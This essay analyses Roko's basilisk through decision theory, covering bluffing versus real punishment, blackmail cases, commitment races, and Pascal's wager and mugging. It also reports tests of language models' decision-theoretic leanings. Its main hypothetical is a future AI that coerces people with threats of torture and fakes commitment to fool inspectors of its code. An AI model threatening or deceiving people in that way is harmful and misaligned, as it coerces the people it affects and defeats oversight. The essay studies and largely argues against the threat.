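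### Why bluffing would be better

The value of a policy of punishment can be written down. Let *B* be what a person's help is worth to the AI and *C* the cost of punishing one person who refuses. Let *r* be the chance that a person helps if the AI really has the policy, and *s* the chance that they help if people think it has the policy but it doesn't. Then, for each person who hears the threat:

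- having the policy is worth *r* × *B* − (1 − *r*) × *C*
- bluffing is worth *s* × *B*
- having the policy is better than bluffing by (*r* − *s*) × *B* − (1 − *r*) × *C*

For Alice, *r* is 1 because she pays if the policy is real, and *s* is 0 because she can always tell when Bob is bluffing. With *B* at 100 and *C* at 1, Bob gains 100 by having the policy.

People today can't read the AI's program. They know the argument from blog posts, articles and videos, and they respond according to how plausible and frightening they find it. They would have the same nightmares and make the same donations whether the AI was going to punish people or spare them. So *r* and *s* are equal, the first part of the difference is zero, and only the loss from punishing people remains. If 10% of people help in either case, carrying out the threat is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1, or 9.1 units per person, while bluffing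 is worth 10, so the AI does better by sparing everyone.

This reconstructs, without the symbols, an argument Yudkowsky made in 2014. He wrote that an AI would much prefer to have people believe its threat without using any resources to carry it out. He compared this to a player in the prisoner's dilemma who convinces the other player that he will cooperate and then defects. He also thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get into Alice's position even if they tried. Yudkowsky said there were further obstacles that he was keeping to himself in case somebody found a way round them. Nobody else can assess those obstacles, so they shouldn't reassure anyone much, but anyone can check the public argument about bluffing.

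Giving people the AI's code might not be enough to change the result. The behaviour of current AI models comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program. An AI that benefited from looking committed to punishment would have a reason to look that way even if it wasn't, so an inspector would have to tell a real commitment from a good imitation.

If *r* and *s* are equal, premise 5 is false, because punishing people gains the AI nothing that bluffing wouldn't have. Premise 4 could still be true for some other reason, such as spite, but the argument gives no grounds for expecting that.

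### Would a benevolent AI torture anyone?

A simpler objection is that Roko's AI is supposed to be benevolent. Yudkowsky considered it obvious that an AI pursuing coherent extrapolated volition would never carry out the threat, because torture and blackmail go against values that most people hold. Roko had already replied to a similar objection by calling the punishment an injustice that a utilitarian would commit.

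His reply is stronger than it may look. Suppose the threat brings the AI forward by one day, saving about 150,000 lives, and the AI then has to punish 500 people who refused, each in a way as bad as 100 deaths. Together, the punishments are as bad as 50,000 deaths, but the threat prevented 150,000. Someone who considers only the total good and bad would have to approve.

CEV isn't utilitarian by definition, though. People might well decide on reflection that they want an AI that never tortures anyone for the greater good. Roko and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely that was, and nobody has run the procedure.

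Even a strict utilitarian AI would prefer to bluff. If people would have given just as much without a real policy of punishment, the AI arrives a day early either way and saves the same 150,000 people. Carrying out the punishments then adds suffering as bad as 50,000 deaths and saves nobody. A benevolent AI has an especially strong reason not to punish, because it counts its victims' pain as part of the cost *C*. An AI that wanted only to exist, or to fill the universe with paperclips, would count only the resources it used.

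### The best case for a real threat

The argument about bluffing works only if *r* and *s* are equal or very nearly equal. The less the AI gives up by punishing people, the closer they must be. Having the policy beats bluffing if *r* − *s* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *C* ÷ *B*. With 10% of people helping and the figures above, that is 0.009, so a real policy would have to persuade about one more person in 110 than a bluff would. Ellsberg's critical risk shows how the AI could lower this figure. A refuser facing a loss of 10,000 units has reason to give up 20 if the chance of punishment is above 1 in 500, so the AI could punish just one refuser in 400, chosen at random. The difference between *r* and *s* would then need to be only about 0.00002. A superintelligence with enormous resources might give up even less by punishing, and it is hard to be sure that the difference is smaller than such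 a tiny number.

A defender of the threat also needs some reason to think that *r* is larger than *s*. One suggestion is that the AI would choose one policy for everyone who has followed the argument, perhaps including people in other possible histories. The number of people makes no difference by itself, because it multiplies the benefits and the costs alike. But if the AI chooses a policy for the whole group, a person only has to model the small part of its reasoning that settles how it treats people like them, not the whole superintelligence. If that part is a short argument that a human can follow, then the human and the AI resemble the two calculators, which show the same answer because they do the same sum.

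*Acausal Normalcy* (Critch, 2023) gives some support to the idea that prediction could take this little computation. In many stories about acausal trade (bargaining between parties who can only reason about each other), each party simulates the other, who is simulating the first, and so on endlessly. Critch points out that they could instead write arguments or proofs about each other, which takes far less computation and needn't go on for ever.

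However, the short argument has to be the one that settles the AI's decision. The AI can follow it to the end and then ask whether anyone would have behaved differently if it had decided to spare them. If the frightened human never considers this question, they will reach the same conclusion whatever the AI decides, just as someone who has been told that a sum comes to 7336 will repeat that number even if the calculator shows something else. If the human does consider it, they have reached the argument about bluffing. Someone whose reasoning matched the AI's all the way through would be in Alice's position, but nobody has shown that a human could do this, or could know that they had.

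A real policy of punishment might bring the AI less help than a false rumour of one. People who understood an AI well enough to see that it really would torture them would be in a good position to stop its builders or to build something better.

### Would norms among advanced agents protect people?

Critch offers a more general reason not to expect punishment. He had heard that thinking about acausal trade had harmed some people's mental health, and he blamed their focus on the worst possible trading partner. In his view, an advanced civilisation would do better to look for norms that a great many others would find agreeable, and his leading candidate is respect for boundaries. A boundary can be a person's skin, the fence round a family's yard or a national border, and respecting it means getting consent from whoever is on the other side. He thinks much of ordinary human morality may already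 approximate such norms.

Torturing people, or copies of them, to influence what they did would be an extreme breach of the norms that advanced agents might share. An AI that expected other agents to treat it worse as a result would have another reason not to punish. But this protection is speculative, and Critch himself strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms. Wei Dai, commenting on Critch's post, asked why civilisations would settle on norms at all when they could merge their goals into one. He added that most of the parties might be AIs that other civilisations had created by accident, which would make their preferences even harder to guess.

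A superintelligence and other advanced agents might also have norms against harming one another that don't protect humans. People have similar norms, but they still farm and kill animals, which can't take part in discussions about what the norms should be.

These doubts weaken one source of reassurance, but even without such norms, an AI that gains nothing by punishing people has no reason to spend resources on it. The norms matter mainly to someone who thinks that *r* is larger than *s*, because they need another reason to expect that the AI won't punish people.

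### Which decision theory do AI models favour?

Researchers can ask existing language models about Newcomb-like problems, although a future superintelligence might reason differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld and colleagues with first showing that more capable models tend to favour EDT over CDT. Anthropic ran the same kind of test on Claude Opus 4.7 for its April 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, and found the same trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the points on Anthropic's graph as almost a straight line, but he also reports that Opus 4.7, when asked directly, answers that it does not endorse EDT.

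The trend may not be specific to EDT. In comments under the LessWrong copy of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, members of the team behind the test explained that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all its questions, so the results fit either theory. They also reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, leaving out some that also measured other attitudes. On 13 of the remaining 17, FDT agreed with EDT, so the model was departing from both theories.

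Whether an AI would carry out the basilisk's threat depends mainly on whether it would stick to a policy after seeing that the policy no longer helps, and the test has only a few problems of this kind. One is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who is good at predicting people will rescue a man from the desert only if she expects him to pay her in town. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. An agent following simple EDT or CDT wouldn't pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert, while an agent following FDT pays and is rescued. Punishing someone who has already refused is similar, because it takes resources and comes too late to benefit the punisher. The team was tentatively planning to measure this tendency separately. Until someone does, a model's preference for EDT over CDT is very little evidence that it would carry out a threat like Roko's.

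Kundu and colleagues also tested how models behave when they have something to gain. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. Six of them always defected at 0%, always cooperated at 100%, and switched to full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often using CDT's reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 7 of 10 games, and less as the similarity rose further. The researchers ran each condition only ten times, and several of the nine models were cheaper ones.

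Models from the same families also responded to worthless evidence of similarity. In another version, the researchers said that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have nothing to do with how a player makes decisions. Of the five models tested this way, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that the score was noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. None of these games let a player punish another for an earlier choice, so applying the result to the basilisk is partly guesswork. But the result does suggest that premise 4 could be true because of a mistake by the AI. An AI that overestimated how closely people's reasoning had matched its own might carry out a threat that gained it nothing.

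## Checking whether a threatened person has reason to comply

Suppose that some future AI really would punish people who refused to help create it, perhaps because the AI had misjudged how well they could model it. Someone who knew this would lose 20 units by helping and 10,000 by refusing, so helping seems the obvious choice. Yet some decision theorists think a rational person ignores blackmail, because blackmailers have no reason to threaten someone they expect to refuse. Three invented cases test that idea.

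### Three cases of blackmail

The first case is mechanical blackmail, from Yudkowsky and Soares. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She predicts people perfectly, and she starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running.

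Under CDT, the victim should pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. EDT gives the same answer. The blackmailer can work this out, so followers of both theories get the letter and lose $1,000. An agent following FDT instead compares two procedures, paying and refusing. If its procedure is to pay, the blackmailer will have foreseen this, and the agent loses $1,000. If its procedure is to refuse, she will have foreseen that and never started the program, so the agent loses nothing. It would therefore refuse even if it got the letter, and so she never sends it one. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer makes her prediction.

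In XOR blackmail (from "exclusive or", meaning one of two things but not both), a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to ask for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this, but it isn't really a threat because the predictor has no control over the termites.

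Under simple EDT, she should pay when the letter arrives, because she loses $1,000 given that she pays and there are no termites, and $1,000,000 given that she refuses and there are termites. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. Suppose one house in 100 has them. An owner who would refuse loses $10,000 on average. An owner who would pay loses just as much to termites and also pays $1,000 in the other 99 cases, for an average loss of $10,990. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because the termites don't depend on her decision or on anyone's prediction of it. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, explains that two standard repairs to EDT fail here. The owner still pays if she knows her own inclinations perfectly, or if she has to choose an act that she would endorse after learning she had chosen it.

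The third case is retro-blackmail, from Soares and Fallenstein. The victim is a wealthy AI system, and the blackmailer is a researcher with a copy of its original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system has a chance to alter itself so that it can never pay, after the researcher has obtained the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

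A system that would take this chance to alter itself is safe, because the researcher can tell from the original code that it would. Under CDT, however, the system should decline, because the prediction depends on the old code and nothing the system does now can affect it. If the researcher has predicted payment, the virus will come whether or not the system alters itself, and the system would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million. If it is sure of that prediction, it would even spend $49 million to avoid the alteration, since its total loss would be $149 million. Under updateless decision theory, the system makes the alteration, because the researcher is predicting the same reasoning that it is now using.

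| Once the demand has arrived | CDT | EDT | Logical decision theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | pay | pay | refuse |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Retro-blackmail | pay | pay | refuse |

### How accurate the predictor has to be

These answers assume a blackmailer who is never wrong, or almost never. Suppose that in mechanical blackmail she always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000. A refuser gets it with probability *e* and then loses $1,000,000. Refusing is better on average if

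*e* × 1,000,000 < 1,000, or *e* < 0.001.

FDT therefore recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is right about refusers more than 99.9% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, at which a refuser loses $900 on average. FDT recommends refusing in that case, even to someone who knows that their letter came by mistake. At 0.11%, a refuser would lose $1,100 on average, and FDT recommends paying. (The paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip, because the average loss would then be only $110.) So even FDT doesn't recommend ignoring all blackmail.

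The same calculation works for any threat. Let *D* be the loss from giving in and *H* the threatened harm. Let *p* be the chance that someone who would give in faces the threat, and *q* the chance that someone who would refuse faces it. Refusing is better on average if *q* × *H* is less than *p* × *D*, that is, if *q* ÷ *p* is less than *D* ÷ *H*. If the choice is between losing 20 units and losing 10,000, *D* ÷ *H* is 1 in 500, so refusers have to face the threat less than a five-hundredth as often as people who give in. The worse the punishment, the more accurate the AI has to be before refusing makes sense, so anyone who can assume an arbitrarily bad punishment can always make refusing look like the worse choice.

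Nobody can currently predict with 99.8% accuracy how an ordinary person will respond to a threat this unusual. If the threatener can't tell refusers from people who give in, *q* equals *p*, and being a refuser gives no protection. A person who was sure of the punishment would then have reason to help under all of these theories. People also can't be sure they will keep refusing. Someone who refuses today might give in after a month of nightmares, and an accurate predictor would take that into account.

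A defender of refusing could reply that the basilisk argument depends on the AI being very good at modelling people. If it can rebuild a dead person faithfully enough for the copy's pain to matter to that person, it can probably also run the copy to find out whether they would ever have given in. It would gain nothing by threatening someone who would never give in. This reply is good for people who die before the AI arrives, but weaker for people who are still alive, because the AI could punish them without being able to model them.

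The AI might also choose a single policy for everyone who has followed the argument. With the earlier figures of 100 units for a person's help and 1 for punishing a refuser, the AI gains overall from a threat that changes people's behaviour if more than 1 person in 101 gives in. One person's refusal has almost no effect on whether the threat is worthwhile, and refusing would protect people only if about 99% of them did it. Under FDT, a person should count the effect of everyone whose decision comes from the same reasoning, but there is no sign that nearly everyone who has heard of the basilisk reasons alike.

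Much therefore depends on premise 5, that the AI punishes people because of how they respond to the prospect of punishment. This premise gives the AI a motive, but it also gives people a reason to refuse if the AI can model them. If the AI instead punishes people out of spite, refusing doesn't make punishment any less likely, and FDT recommends helping, just as CDT does.

### Does accepting a logical decision theory make a person vulnerable?

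In 2014, David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that the problem lay with the reader. He argued that someone committed to timeless decision theory made the blackmail more likely just by thinking about it, while someone who rejected the theories behind the basilisk had nothing to fear. Yudkowsky's 2010 comment under Roko's post had taken a very different view, describing an "obvious equilibrium" in which people take part in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail.

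Auerbach was largely right about the AI, since CDT and simple EDT give it no reason to punish anyone for a past refusal. But he was wrong about the person being threatened. In mechanical blackmail, the victims who pay are the ones who follow CDT or EDT. Similarly, a follower of CDT who is convinced that the AI will punish refusers has an ordinary causal reason to help, because refusing now would cause the punishment later. Rejecting timeless decision theory therefore doesn't by itself protect someone who already believes in the threat, though it might protect them indirectly if they also conclude that no AI would reason that way.

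Yudkowsky's position had a weakness too. In the same comment he admitted that nobody could yet prove his position formally, and he told Roko not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. If ignoring blackmail worked reliably, thinking about the blackmailers in detail would do no harm. The 2017 paper on FDT works through examples in which the agent refuses, but it doesn't prove that an agent following FDT would refuse in general.

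The earlier example of Alice and Bob shows why a proof is hard to find. Suppose they both follow a logical decision theory and can read each other's programs. If Alice's program pays anyone who is certain to punish her for refusing, Bob does best with a program that is certain to punish refusal. If her program refuses to pay no matter what Bob does, he does best to leave her alone. But if Bob's program punishes refusal no matter what Alice's program does, she does best to pay. Each of them therefore wants the other to have to treat their program as fixed, and telling both to choose the best policy doesn't settle whose program will be treated that way.

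### Threats and trades

Logical decision theories recommend meeting some demands and refusing others. An agent following functional decision theory pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail. In both cases it follows the procedure that does best when others can foresee it.

By the usual test, a demand is a threat if refusing it leaves someone worse off than if the other party had never been there. The blackmailer's demand meets this test. The driver is offering a trade, because without her the hitchhiker would die in the desert anyway. A policy of accepting good trades attracts more of them, just as a policy of giving in to threats attracts more threats.

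People can disagree, though, about what to compare a refusal with. In a 1969 essay on coercion, Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every morning. One day the owner says he will skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer when compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat when compared with how the owner ought to treat him.

The same problem arises with an AI that rewards only its helpers. This is an offer compared with a world without the AI, but a penalty for those who didn't help compared with a world in which the AI shares its wealth with everyone. Torturing a living person is a threat on either comparison, so the dispute doesn't affect the version that frightens people most.

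### Commitment races and the ultimatum rule

Disagreement about what counts as a threat can be disastrous if both sides have bound themselves to resist. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, imagines two AIs that think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. In a commitment race, each side hurries to limit its own options before the other does. Kokotajlo compares such cases to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel first, but they crash if both do it at the same moment.

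Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into such races. He explains this with the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of a $10 prize and both get nothing unless the other agrees. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player demanded $6 and seemed committed to it, Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so a fair demand would do at least as well. Yudkowsky would agree to a demand of $8 with a probability slightly below 5/8, so the other player wouldn't gain by rushing to commit to a larger demand.

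Under this rule, Yudkowsky would respond to a demand for $6 by agreeing about five times in six, getting $4 each time. His average would be $3.33, less than the $4 he would get by always agreeing. But the rule does less damage than always refusing unfair demands, because he would still reach agreement about five times in six with a player who sincerely believes that $6 is fair.

Under this rule, a person would almost always refuse the basilisk, because the fair gain for an AI that threatens people is zero. With the same figures as before, the person would help with a probability just under 1 in 101. That makes the threat unprofitable, but it protects the person only if the AI takes the rule into account. If the AI carries out its threat regardless, the person still has a 99% chance of being punished.

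A superintelligence might not stay out of commitment races. Kokotajlo has said he is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could avoid being influenced if it made its own commitment before simulating the other side. The post's author soon added a note about a possibly fatal flaw in this argument. A narrower claim survived, which was that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

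### The dispute over functional decision theory

The case for refusing after a demand has arrived usually relies on FDT or something similar, and academic philosophers have mostly not accepted FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog at first counted Levinstein as FDT's one academic supporter, but corrected the number to zero after learning that Levinstein doesn't accept it either. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) came out a few days later, and its author, who claimed to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, volunteered to be counted as a supporter.

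One of the main objections to functional decision theory (FDT) is about blackmail. Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not perfect, and the victim will never face such a situation again. Schwarz considers it insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed, but this victim already has been, and nothing they do now can change that. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

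Another of his examples is closer to what Roko's AI would do. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them despite the misery. Likewise, an AI that punished people in order to have been created sooner would be accepting a loss to bring about something that had already happened.

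In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) gives a more extreme case. You must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to take Right. She would not have put it there if she had expected you to take Left. You know all this from a note she wrote. FDT recommends taking Left. MacAskill objects that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should choose the better outcome.

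Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, replied in the comments that one should judge a policy by its expected value before anyone knows what is in the boxes. Someone whose policy is to take Left saves $100 almost every time and burns to death once in a trillion trillion times. Even if dying were as bad as losing $10 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be only a hundred-billionth of a dollar. This is a strong argument for adopting the policy in advance, but it is much less convincing as a reason to take Left for someone who can already see the bomb there.

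MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever an ordinary one shows none, and only then. The two calculators do the same sums only if a minus sign means "positive" in that country. This is a serious problem for the basilisk argument, which depends on a human's rough idea of a superintelligence counting as the same reasoning as the superintelligence's own. MacAskill adds that most predictors wouldn't copy anyone's reasoning. A predictor might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. FDT treats that as a mere correlation, so it gives people no reason to refuse a blackmailer who chooses victims by nationality.

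Defenders of FDT often answer that its followers end up better off. Schwarz agrees that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, partly because they face less blackmail. But he points out that among people who have already received a demand, the ones who pay do better. Replying to a related objection, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Bentham's Bulldog post argued that theories should be compared only on fair problems, in which the outcome depends on what people do. Any theory does badly if someone punishes people simply for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no precise definition of a fair problem.

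The critics don't think people should be easy to blackmail, however. MacAskill suggests that it can be right to become someone who refuses, and still right to give in once the demand has arrived. Some defenders of CDT make a similar compromise over Newcomb's problem. Schwarz would design an agent that follows CDT but is too proud or vengeful to give in, which would deter blackmailers without any new decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to reconcile the two camps. Everyone agrees that it is better to commit in advance to refusing, so a person could commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. They would then act like a follower of FDT without having to believe that refusing is rational once the threat has been made.

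These compromises suit the basilisk better than they suit an ordinary blackmail letter. Someone who hears the argument today is still in the earlier position, because nobody has built the AI and it has not chosen a policy. Under both CDT and FDT, one reason to refuse is that people's refusals might persuade a future AI that such threats don't work. However, one person's refusal contributes very little to this, and it does nothing against an AI that would punish them regardless. A person can dismiss that AI only on the grounds that it is improbable.

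## Weighing a tiny probability against an enormous punishment

Ben, the invented sceptic who gives the whole argument a probability of 1 in 37,000, has reason to help only if the punishment is worse than about 740,000 units. Anyone retelling the argument can make the punishment that bad by adding a few words. Pascal relied on the same move, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is mistaken and, if so, why.

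### An infinite stake

Pascal's wager is usually set out as a table. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the payoffs *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ can be any finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

Let *p* be the probability that God exists, and let *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ be finite payoffs. The expected value of wagering for God is *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁. This is infinite for any positive *p*, because infinity multiplied by a positive number is infinite, and adding a finite number doesn't change that. The expected value of wagering against God is *p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃, which is finite. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected value even if *p* is one in a trillion.

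Setting *p* to exactly zero blocks the argument, since zero times infinity is taken to be zero. But Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that this seems dogmatic, because our evidence against God's existence could hardly be that decisive. The same goes for the basilisk, because the idea of a punishing AI isn't self-contradictory, even if such an AI may be very unlikely.

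Alan Hájek's own objection is that the infinity proves too much. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected value is ½ × ∞ plus half of something finite, which is again infinite. You could instead wager for God only if you win a lottery with a million tickets, and the expected value would be the same. You could even ignore Pascal and go for a hamburger, since there is some chance that you will end up believing in God anyway. If every option has the same infinite expected value, Pascal's premises don't show that rationality requires you to wager for God. (Roko's plan to buy a lottery ticket and promise the winnings has a similar look, although he was relying on many worlds.)

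In defense of the wager, the philosopher Bradley Monton argued that if the coin lands tails, you have the same reason to toss it again, so you will sooner or later wager for God. Other defenders say that a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward is obviously better than a 0.1 chance, so people should choose whatever makes the reward most likely. That seems right, but it means giving up the arithmetic in which multiplying infinity by a probability changes nothing. Hájek doubts that the replacement fits Pascal's idea of salvation as the best thing possible.

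Some retellings of the basilisk threaten eternal torture, which makes the infinite payoff a loss for refusing to help instead of a reward for helping. Tossing a coin to decide whether to help would still have an infinite expected loss, because half of an infinite loss is infinite. Only helping outright could avoid this, and only if it made the reader perfectly safe. But a person who tries to help might give up later, or misjudge what the AI would count as helping. If there is any chance of that, helping also has an infinite expected loss, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer it to an unrelated action, such as eating a hamburger.

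The standard versions of expected value theory exclude infinite values. They require that if you prefer salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing, some gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good to you as $1. If salvation is infinitely good, there is no such gamble, because any chance of salvation above zero, even one in a trillion, is better than the dollar, and zero chance is worse.

None of this refutes the wager, because a large enough finite punishment also works. Hájek and Jackson observe that the wager only has to persuade its actual audience, which is finite, so someone in it gives the basilisk the lowest positive probability. If that probability is one in a trillion and helping would make a person 20 units worse off, a punishment worse than 20 trillion units is enough to persuade everyone who gives the basilisk a positive probability and multiplies it by the size of the punishment.

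### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky introduced the best-known finite version in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if he isn't paid. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) replaced the threat with an offer and added specific numbers.

In Bostrom's dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times that amount the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger gets him to admit that there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his promise, then raises the offer to 2,000 times the amount. Pascal refuses again, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to come up with 20,000 livres than with 100.

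The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the trade fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal's expected gain is 1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion, or 100 happy days, in exchange for the one day his money is worth. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

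If Pascal made a mistake, he made it before the multiplication. When the mugger was offering money, Pascal lowered his probability that the mugger would pay as the offer rose. But he then agreed to a single probability for every possible promise, so the mugger could promise a reward large enough to offset it.

Yudkowsky's version shows why being more careful might not be enough. His stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers about 7.6 trillion threes high. Under Solomonoff induction, a formal account of reasoning, a hypothesis's probability halves for every extra binary digit needed to describe it. If another arrow takes ten more digits to describe, the probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out. The stranger can therefore always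 raise the stake by more than the probability falls.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and he later said he had coined the term to illustrate what he considered a fallacy. He worried about an AI that did the multiplication and had no instinct to refuse.

Unlike the mugging, the basilisk has no mugger, so the reader supplies the AI, its motives and the size of the punishment, and may make the punishment worse every time they think about it. Hájek and Jackson also extend the mugging to cases where nobody makes an offer. Any stranger in a crowd might secretly be willing to reward you beyond measure for your wallet, so the same reasoning applies before anyone asks for it. The basilisk doesn't need magic, however, and its punishment can be limited by the energy and matter the AI can reach. Such an AI could not torture 3↑↑↑↑3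 people, but it might manage a punishment much worse than 740,000 units.

Pascal acted on a view that decision theorists call fanaticism. It holds that for any finite good and any probability above zero, however small, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the first good for certain. In Hájek and Jackson's example, a donation is sure to save 1,000 people from malaria. A fanatic must accept that a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving some larger number would be better. A billion people might be enough, since the expected number saved is then 100,000.

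### Three ways to resist

One way to resist the argument is to deny that outcomes can get worse without limit. Suppose no punishment, however long, can count for more than 500,000 units. Giving up 20 units to avoid a punishment then makes sense only if its probability is above 1 in 25,000, so Ben can ignore all versions of the basilisk, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

The drawback is that differences between very bad outcomes almost disappear. Suppose a million years of torture counts as 499,500 units and a trillion years as at most 500,000. Someone certain to face the million years would then do no worse by exchanging them for a 99.9% chance of a trillion years and a 0.1% chance of escaping altogether, because 99.9% of 500,000 is 499,500. Most people would want a better chance of escape before risking a punishment a million times as long.

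Ignoring probabilities below some threshold is probably closer to what most people think they do, but proposed thresholds vary widely. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, suggested about 1 in 100,000, and the twentieth-century mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million. Monton's threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, which would just allow Bostrom's Pascal to refuse the mugger, although he would have to pay if he found the mugger ten times as believable. Ben's probability of 1 in 37,000 is above all three thresholds, so none of them would help him. Someone who gives each of the six premises a probability of 0.1 gets a combined probability of 1 in a million, exactly Borel's threshold.

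A higher threshold can rule out ordinary precautions. Driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death. Someone with Condorcet's threshold would ignore that risk on every trip and never wear a seat belt, even though over a thousand such trips it adds up to about 1 in 1,000. They could avoid this by considering all the trips together, but then whether they wear a seat belt depends on how they group their decisions. Hájek and Jackson report a related argument by the philosopher Petra Kosonen that people who ignore small probabilities can be led to accept a series of bets that is guaranteed to lose them money.

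A tiny probability sometimes seems worth acting on. In one example, a warlord has a medicine that could save millions of people and will release it if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing over the wallet seems reasonable, or at least much more reasonable than giving it to the mugger. Some philosophers, including Monton, conclude that people may ignore possibilities that are far-fetched, but not ones that are merely improbable. Snow is familiar, though rare in Los Angeles, whereas nobody has met an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, which Bostrom's mugger claims to be. This view fits many people's reaction to the basilisk, but it won't persuade Ana, who gave the six premises a combined probability of about 1 in 5 and doesn't find them far-fetched.

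The remaining way is to lower the probability as the claimed stake grows, as Pascal did when the mugger was offering money. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a principle for doing this, now known as the leverage penalty, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. If the lives of *N* people depend on one person's decision, only one of them can be the person deciding. So before you look at any evidence, your chance of being that person is no more than about 1 in *N*. Multiplying *N* lives by 1/*N* gives one life, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

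Yudkowsky described the drawback of this approach in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by a googol of zeros) for five dollars, then snaps their fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. Someone who started with a probability below one in a googolplex must still believe the offer is bogus, because nothing a human being could see would be strong enough evidence to overcome such a low starting probability. If the evidence favours the stranger's story by a million to one, then under the penalty you act as though a million lives were at stake, whatever number the stranger names. Yudkowsky found this odd, but he saw no better candidate than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty.

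Hanson's penalty doesn't apply directly to the basilisk, because the basilisk threatens the reader rather than a crowd of strangers. One could extend the penalty by counting moments instead of people. If a life included a billion years of punishment, the person could still avoid it during very few of that life's moments, so it would be surprising to find oneself in one of those few. This extension is strained, and it raises the same disputes about counting observers as the argument that the reader may already be a simulation.

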